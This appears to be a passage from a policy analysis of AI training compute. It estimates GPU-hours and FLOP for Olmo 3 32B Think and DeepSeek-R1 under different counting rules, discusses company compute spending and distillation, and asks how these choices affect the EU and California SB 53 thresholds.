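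Suppose reinforcement learning takes 5 per cent of a model's final-run FLOP and the rest runs at 23 per cent utilisation, the median for pretraining. Reinforcement learning then makes up 11 per cent of the cost under the main text's utilisation range and 28 per cent under the appendix's. Moving from the first range to the second raises the model's total cost by 23 per cent, which would raise a final-run share of 12 per cent to 15. If utilisation were as low as the 1.4 per cent estimated above for Olmo 3's largest reinforcement learning run, reinforcement learning would make up almost half of the cost. On this evidence the appendix's range is more plausible, since 1.4 per cent is well outside the main text's range.

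### Do followers need fewer experiments?

If followers can learn what works from the leaders, final runs should take up a larger share of the followers' budgets. Denain and Wu tested this idea against their three cases. MiniMax fits it, since the share it spent on final runs was more than twice OpenAI's. Anthropic has also accused MiniMax of distilling its Claude models through more than 13 million exchanges. Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's and doesn't clearly fit. Denain and Wu draw no firm conclusion because they have only three companies and the margins of error are wide.

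The only supporting case depends on Hailuo 02. If the video models are excluded and the budget is unchanged, MiniMax's share is almost identical to Z.ai's.

If a follower could match OpenAI's final runs with a tenth of the other R&D, it would spend $0.94 on other R&D for every dollar of final runs, and final runs would take about half of its budget. In the table, MiniMax spent $3.40 on other R&D per dollar of final runs, and Z.ai spent $7.10. These are about a third and three quarters of OpenAI's ratio. They don't prove that copying saved anything, because the companies were also preparing future models and had different products.

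OpenAI spent about $4.5 billion on R&D outside its final runs, about 41 times as much as MiniMax and 24 times as much as Z.ai. But OpenAI's final runs also cost 15 to 18 times as much as theirs, and smaller models need smaller trials. A better test would compare what two companies spent to reach the same ability at different times.

Two weeks after Denain and Wu's article, Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) took a more sceptical view. It examines whether companies with a tenth of the leaders' compute can make up the difference by copying the leaders' methods or training on their outputs.

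Methods spread between developers. Academics came close to reproducing the protein-structure model AlphaFold 2 within seven months, and several companies released their own reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1. Epoch AI estimates 4×10^24 FLOP for DeepSeek-R1 and speculatively guesses 4×10^25 for o1. If the guess is right, DeepSeek-R1's final runs used a tenth as much compute as o1's. However, the comparison leaves out the compute used for trials, and the two models started from different base models.

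Epoch AI doubts that copying closes a tenfold gap. Even a follower that understood a new method on the day of its release would need perhaps three months for its own training run, and the leader would keep advancing in the meantime. Leaders can also copy followers, especially those that publish their models and methods. The essay cites MiniMax and Zhipu, which still spend much more on experiments than on final runs, as a sign that borrowed knowledge has not replaced experimentation. This argument reinterprets Denain and Wu's finding and adds no new evidence.

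Training on a leading model's outputs, known as distillation, may save more compute. About 4 billion tokens were enough to transfer much of R1's reasoning to smaller models, and MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion from Claude. Smaller students learn less. On the AIME mathematics competition, R1 scored 79.8 per cent, its 32-billion-parameter student 72.6 and its 1.5-billion-parameter student 28.9. Epoch AI guesses, with low confidence, that distillation cuts the compute needed for a broad set of abilities several-fold, but not tenfold.

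Even then, a follower that wants its model to reason well across many kinds of task will probably need its own large-scale reinforcement learning and the software environments for it. It can probably skip many of the experiments needed to discover a method, but is less likely to avoid those needed to make the method work on its own model.

### Company accounts since March 2026

Denain and Wu hoped that share offerings by Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX would provide more cases. On 26 October 2026, Anthropic submitted its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which American law requires before a public share sale. It was the first of the large model developers' accounts to include a detailed compute bill.

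Anthropic's compute and infrastructure expense for the first half of 2026 was $8.945 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Most of it went to research and development, and an estimated less than a third went to serving customers, according to Downing's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026).

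More than half of $8.945 billion over six months is at least $4.5 billion. For all of 2025, Epoch AI put Anthropic's R&D compute at $4.1 billion and its compute for serving customers at $2.7 billion, based on press reports of the company's projections. The filing broadly supports the combined total of $6.8 billion. *Anthropic*, a profile by the private-company research firm Sacra, gives $4.381 billion for the first nine months of that year. The projections therefore imply about $2.4 billion for the last quarter, which is plausible given how fast spending was rising.

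A split between research and customers gives the budget in Denain and Wu's fraction, but not the cost of the final runs. Estimating the fraction for Anthropic would still require the FLOP or GPU-hours of each released Claude model.

Anthropic's third quarter also shows that spending can be a poor measure of the amount of computing. The company amended its filing on 2 November, and Sacra gives compute and infrastructure expense of $9.863 billion for July to September, more than in the previous six months combined. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that about $5 billion of that was for capacity under short-term commitments, which Anthropic described as significantly more expensive than its multi-year contracts. If short-term capacity cost twice as much per hour, the quarter's spending bought only as much computing as about $7.4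 billion would have at long-term prices. If a company ran its experiments on the expensive capacity and its final runs on the cheaper capacity, the experiments' share of the cost would exceed their share of the GPU-hours.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that R&D and serving customers each took roughly half of OpenAI's compute in 2025. In 2024, by the figures above, R&D took 74 per cent of the spending on the two. R&D spending could still have risen in 2025, because the total was much larger. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. That implies a 2025 budget of about $17 billion, half of which is close to the $9 billion projected for R&D.

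Epoch AI argues that GPT-5's final run took less compute than GPT-4.5's, but that developing GPT-5, including experiments, probably took more in total. Someone who looked only at final-run figures would have concluded that OpenAI needed less compute for its new model.

SpaceX, which now owns the developer of the Grok models, rents some of its data-centre capacity to other companies, including Anthropic and Google, so the data-centre spending in its accounts overstates what its own researchers use. At Google and Meta, the AI laboratories share hardware with the parent company's other businesses. Epoch AI can only estimate that Google DeepMind had between about 1 million and 2.5 million H100 equivalents of computing capacity at the end of 2025, and that range includes capacity used to serve customers as well as capacity used for research.

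## How far apart are the totals that different rules give?

Published figures are detailed enough to calculate the compute of two reasoning models, Olmo 3 32B Think and DeepSeek-R1, under several rules. The legal classifications below are interpretations of the published wording, because no regulator or court has ruled on either pipeline.

### Olmo 3 32B Think

The smallest total covers only the stages that 32B Think did not share with any other release. DPO took 661 GPU-hours, the reinforcement learning trainer 27,400 and the rollout generator 68,500, for a total of 96,561. Morrison and colleagues call this the model's post-training. The SFT that 32B Think shared with 32B Instruct took another 18,070 GPU-hours, which brings the total to 114,631.

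Adding the whole inherited base gives the weight lineage:

96,561 + 1,120,912 = 1,217,473 GPU-hours.

Next we add a share of the 6.85 million development hours, and the result depends on how we divide them. One method multiplies the hours of every final run by the overall multiplier of 5.61, which assumes that each final GPU-hour needed the same amount of experimentation. Another uses each stage's own multiplier. The table shows final runs and development together, in thousands of GPU-hours.

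| Stage | Final runs | With the overall multiplier | With stage multipliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 1,050 | 5,894 | 3,331 |
| Mid-training and long-context extension | 53 | 295 | 2,097 |
| SFT on reasoning | 18 | 101 | 254 |
| DPO | 0.7 | 4 | 23 |
| Reinforcement learning | 96 | 538 | 1,170 |
| Total | 1,217 | 6,832 | 6,875 |

The two totals differ by less than 1 per cent. The lineage of 32B Think accounts for 82 to 85 per cent of the family's final compute at every stage except DPO, so any proportional method assigns it about that share of the trials.

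For the stages after the split from Instruct, the two methods' totals differ by more than a factor of two. The overall multiplier gives 542,000 GPU-hours for DPO and reinforcement learning, while the stage multipliers give 1.19 million. Including the shared SFT raises these totals to 643,000 and 1.45 million. The overall multiplier is too low for these stages because most of the compute used to calculate it is pretraining, which needed relatively few trials for its size.

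The stage multipliers have a weakness too, since they assume that a model with a long final run also had proportionally long trials. Dividing each stage's development hours equally among the four released models gives 32B Think 437,000 GPU-hours after the split, and 2.93 million in total. The published data don't show which division is most accurate. Trials with Think's long rollouts probably took far more compute than trials for Instruct, so an equal division is probably too low for Think. But many trials may have used the 7B model, and their results informed the training of both sizes. The only firm limits on 32B Think's hours after the split are 97,000 GPU-hours, if none of the trials were for this model, and 1.46 million, if all the DPO and reinforcement learning trials were.

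The totals for this one model therefore range from 96,561 to 6.88 million GPU-hours, a factor of 71. At $2 per GPU-hour, the cost ranges from $193,000 to $13.8 million.

### Does Olmo 3's synthetic data count?

None of these totals includes the 4.87 million GPU-hours on AMD processors that the Allen Institute used to generate data. The European Commission's guidelines do not require a provider to count the compute used to generate publicly accessible synthetic data. The institute has published the post-training datasets for Olmo 3, so the exemption probably covers the examples in them.

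It is less certain that the exemption covers all 4.87 million hours, because some of the generated answers never appeared in a published dataset. The guidelines don't state whether generating those answers still counts or whether publishing the selected data is enough. The second, more lenient reading seems more sensible, since the exemption would otherwise be of little use to anyone who filters data before publishing it.

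The choice of counting rule has no legal effect for Olmo 3. Each AMD die peaks at about 1.9×10^14 FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic. At an assumed 5 per cent utilisation, data generation for the whole family took about 1.7×10^23 FLOP. By the rules of thumb, the weight lineage of 32B Think took about 1.1×10^24 FLOP. Together they are about 13 per cent of the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

Counting all the development compute wouldn't change this either. Final pretraining of the 32B model averaged 2.8×10^14 FLOP per second per GPU, including interruptions. At that rate, all 8.34 million GPU-hours of training and trials would total 8.4×10^24 FLOP. The true total must be lower, because the reinforcement learning runs were much less efficient.

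### DeepSeek-R1 with and without R1-Zero

R1-Zero, which contributed only written solutions to R1's pipeline, accounts for 101,000 of the 147,000 GPU-hours that DeepSeek reported. The totals for R1's post-training build up as follows, and the first two depend on the earlier estimate of about 18,000 GPU-hours for the second SFT and the last reinforcement learning stage.

| What the total includes | GPU-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
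|---|---|---|
| Second SFT and last reinforcement learning stage | About 18,000 | $36,000 |
| The above and data creation | About 23,000 | $46,000 |
| The above, the first SFT and the first reinforcement learning stage | 46,000 | $92,000 |
| The above and R1-Zero | 147,000 | $294,000 |

Under the Commission's guidelines, R1-Zero's training counts unless learning from another model's written answers is a form of distillation. The case for counting the training is good, since *DeepSeek-R1* says its pipeline lets R1 inherit R1-Zero's reasoning capabilities.

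Neither reading, applied consistently, gives a total of 46,000 GPU-hours. That figure omits R1-Zero but includes the training of Dev1 and Dev2, whose weights did not pass into R1 either. If the exemption for distillation covers R1-Zero, it should also cover Dev2 and probably Dev1, which leaves about 23,000 GPU-hours. If it doesn't, all three models count and the total is 147,000. The 46,000 figure is still useful as a measure of the compute needed to produce R1 by a developer that already had R1-Zero.

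Exempting reward models changes the total far less. DeepSeek trained the helpfulness model on 66,000 pairs of answers and the safety model on 106,000 labelled answers, in one pass each, with a limit of 8,192 tokens. The two models were therefore trained on at most 1.95 billion tokens in total. If both were the size of R1, training them took no more than 4.3×10^20 FLOP, or about 300 GPU-hours at 40 per cent utilisation.

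In FLOP, the unit that the law uses, even R1-Zero is small beside the base model. Its answers could not exceed 32,768 tokens in the first 8,200 steps or 65,536 in the remaining 2,200, so the run generated at most

512 × (8,200 × 32,768 + 2,200 × 65,536) = 2.1×10^11 tokens.

To the usual 8 FLOP per active parameter for each token, DeepSeek's method adds 2 by comparing the model with a frozen earlier copy of itself. With 37 billion active parameters, the upper limit is

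10 × 3.7×10^10 × 2.1×10^11 = 7.8×10^22 FLOP.

Pretraining took about 3.3×10^24 FLOP, so R1-Zero added at most 2.4 per cent by this rule. The rule leaves out compute that grows with answer length, but even if we triple the result to allow for that, R1-Zero adds only 7 per cent and the cumulative total stays near a third of the EU threshold. Including R1-Zero therefore has little effect on the total counted towards the threshold, although it multiplies the reported post-training cost by 3.2.

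Differences in scope can also reverse a comparison between models. The published totals are 147,000 GPU-hours for DeepSeek's R1 and 96,561 for Olmo's 32B Think, but the R1 total includes R1-Zero and data creation, while the 32B Think total leaves out data generation and SFT. If we count only SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning for these two models, 32B Think took 114,631 GPU-hours and R1 took 41,000, including the runs for Dev1 and Dev2.

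### When the choice changes a legal result

Neither model is close to a threshold, so consider one that is. Let T be its total under a narrow rule and e the extra compute that a broader rule would add, as a fraction of T. The broader rule pushes the model over 10^25 FLOP only if

10^25 / (1 + e) < T ≤ 10^25.

Adding 2.4 per cent, R1-Zero's upper limit, would push a model over the 10^25 FLOP line only if its narrow total is above 9.8×10^24. Adding 15 per cent would do so for models above 8.7×10^24. Counting trials would affect many more models, because with a development multiplier of 2.9, the lower of the two FLOP-based estimates for Olmo 3, any model above 3.4×10^24 would cross the line.

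Suppose a developer pretrains a model with 8.4×10^24 FLOP, then uses another 10^24 FLOP to fine-tune it on answers written by specialist models and then train it with reinforcement learning. The specialists' answers are private, and generating them took 3×10^23 FLOP, including all the rejected samples. The specialists' own reinforcement learning took 8×10^23 FLOP.

| Running total | FLOP |
|---|---|
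| Weight lineage | 9.4×10^24 |
| With private data generation | 9.7×10^24 |
| With the training of the specialists | 1.05×10^25 |

If imitating written answers counts as distillation, the developer can leave out the specialists' training and report 9.7×10^24, just below the threshold. If it doesn't, the total is 1.05×10^25 and the developer must notify the Commission. The distinction may be hard to enforce, because the two totals differ by 8 per cent, well within the 30 per cent margin for estimates.

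California's SB 53 raises a different problem near 10^26 FLOP because it includes reinforcement learning without saying which parts to count. Suppose a model uses 8.2×10^25 FLOP for pretraining and 1.5×10^25 for reinforcement learning updates, a total of 9.7×10^25. Generating the tokens used in the updates takes a third as much compute as the updates, or 5×10^24 FLOP, which raises the total to 1.02×10^26. If the developer discarded half of the generated tokens before training, generation took 10^25 FLOP and the total is 1.07×10^26.

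The law most likely includes the rollouts, but a developer who applied the 6ND rule to every stage would report 9.7×10^25 and conclude that SB 53 did not apply to the model. This mistake becomes more likely as reinforcement learning makes up a larger share of training.

When a company modifies someone else's model, the choice of rule affects both the company's total and the limit it is compared with. Suppose the original model took 3×10^24 FLOP, so the one-third limit is 10^24. The modifier uses 10^23 on SFT, 6×10^23 on reinforcement learning updates, 2×10^23 on rollouts and 2×10^23 on private rejection sampling. The sum is 1.1×10^24, slightly above the limit.

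But an original model of this size is below the threshold for systemic risk, and the Commission's narrower definition, which counts only compute that directly contributes to parameter updates, probably applies. That definition would exclude rejection sampling, leaving a total of 9×10^23, or 7×10^23 if it also excludes the rollouts. The company would not become a provider under either total.

If every number were ten times as large, the original model, at 3×10^25 FLOP, would be presumed to have systemic risk, and the cumulative definition would apply. Private rejection sampling would then count, bringing the company's total to 1.1×10^25, above the limit of 10^25. The company would become a provider, with the additional duties for systemic risk, although it did proportionally the same work.

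The limit also depends on what the original developer counted. If the developer had included its teachers' training and published a total of 3.6×10^25, the limit would be a third of that, 1.2×10^25, and the modifier would be below it. A modifier therefore needs to know which items the original total contains, and a fair comparison would count the same items on both sides.

### What does Anthropic's 10^26 figure include?

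On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer reported that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 operations to train, and that many took considerably less (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). Leading companies rarely make such figures public.

The meaning of this figure depends on whether it includes reinforcement learning. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report on the article, describes it as the compute for a single training run, in contrast to the large amounts that still go into experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. By that description, the figure might cover only pretraining.

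Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, made the same statement on social media. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the discussion site LessWrong, he later clarified that the figure includes post-training and reinforcement learning. This account is second-hand but more specific than the news report. The figure most likely covers the final runs, from pretraining to the last reinforcement learning stage, and excludes experiments.

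The published accounts don't specify whether the figure includes rollouts, private synthetic data or the training of teacher models. They also don't give the number format. In a reply to backslashN, Vladimir Nesov described an earlier guess of 3×10^26 operations for the Claude Opus 4 models, based on 8-bit arithmetic. Chips typically perform about twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones, so an outsider who estimates operations from processor time needs to know which format the developer used. SB 53 counts integer and floating-point operations without adjusting for their precision.

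The word "most" also allows exceptions. Nesov thinks the statement is consistent with Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, having used more than 10^26 operations. One model above that threshold would be enough to make the company a frontier developer under SB 53.

If the figure covers the final runs and their rollouts, it can fairly be compared with California's threshold. It can't show whether a model is below the EU's threshold, which is ten times lower. It would also be of little use under a rule that counted experiments. In an illustrative ratio for OpenAI in 2024, all research compute came to 5.7 times the FLOP of the final runs. At that ratio, any model whose final runs used more than about 1.8×10^25 FLOP would exceed 10^26 under such a rule.

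Kaplan attributes the low figures to more efficient training and expects that a developer might stay at the frontier without any single run exceeding 10^26. A more complete count would not fix that problem. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic has argued since June 2026 for lowering the threshold for large developers to 10^25.

Kaplan's article is mainly about a different measure, pretraining loss, which shows how well a model predicts text before post-training. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed using it to set common limits for AI companies. Kaplan objects that it leaves out reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same pretraining loss, but on Anthropic's version of a combined index of test results they score 127 and 142.5. Kaplan also expects a limit on pretraining alone to push developers to train smaller base models with more reinforcement learning,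 or to move ordinary text prediction into the reinforcement learning stage. A compute threshold that omitted rollouts or teachers would similarly encourage developers to shift work into whatever the rule left out.

### What a developer would have to publish

Two recent proposals would make companies' use of compute more visible. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes three measures for public tracking, including compute allocation. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that each company log all its workloads and the GPU-hours each one uses. Its illustration also records the chip type, the model and the data. The company would then publish the share of its compute that went to improving capabilities, which is 66 per cent in one of the paper's examples.

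Both proposals are meant to show the pace of development across a company, and a company-wide percentage doesn't give the total for any one model. The underlying log could give that total if it also recorded each run's starting checkpoint and utilisation. Dean and Larsen consider their basic method too easy to cheat, but argue that further checks could limit the error to about 6 per cent.

This table lists the items needed to calculate every total above. The last two columns show how much of each item is public for the two worked cases.

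| Item | Olmo 3 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| A stage table with the starting checkpoint, tokens and GPU-hours of every final run | Yes | Checkpoints yes, but one combined figure for two SFT and two reinforcement learning stages |
| Shared runs, each listed once, with the releases that depend on them | Yes | Yes for the base model and R1-Zero |
| Tokens generated for training data, including discarded samples, and whether the data is public | Public data, but only total hours for generation | Private data, with total hours but no acceptance rate |
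| Training compute for teachers and reward models | Not listed separately | R1-Zero only |
| Development hours by stage and model, with the number of runs | By stage only, without the number of runs | No |
| Chip type, number format and utilisation for each stage, including trials | Chip type yes, utilisation for some final stages | Chip type yes, utilisation no |

For Olmo 3, it would be most useful to know how the 1.30 million GPU-hours of reinforcement learning trials were split among the four models, since the estimates for 32B Think vary mainly because that split is unknown. DeepSeek could remove most of the uncertainty about R1's weight lineage by breaking down the 41,000 GPU-hours into their four stages.
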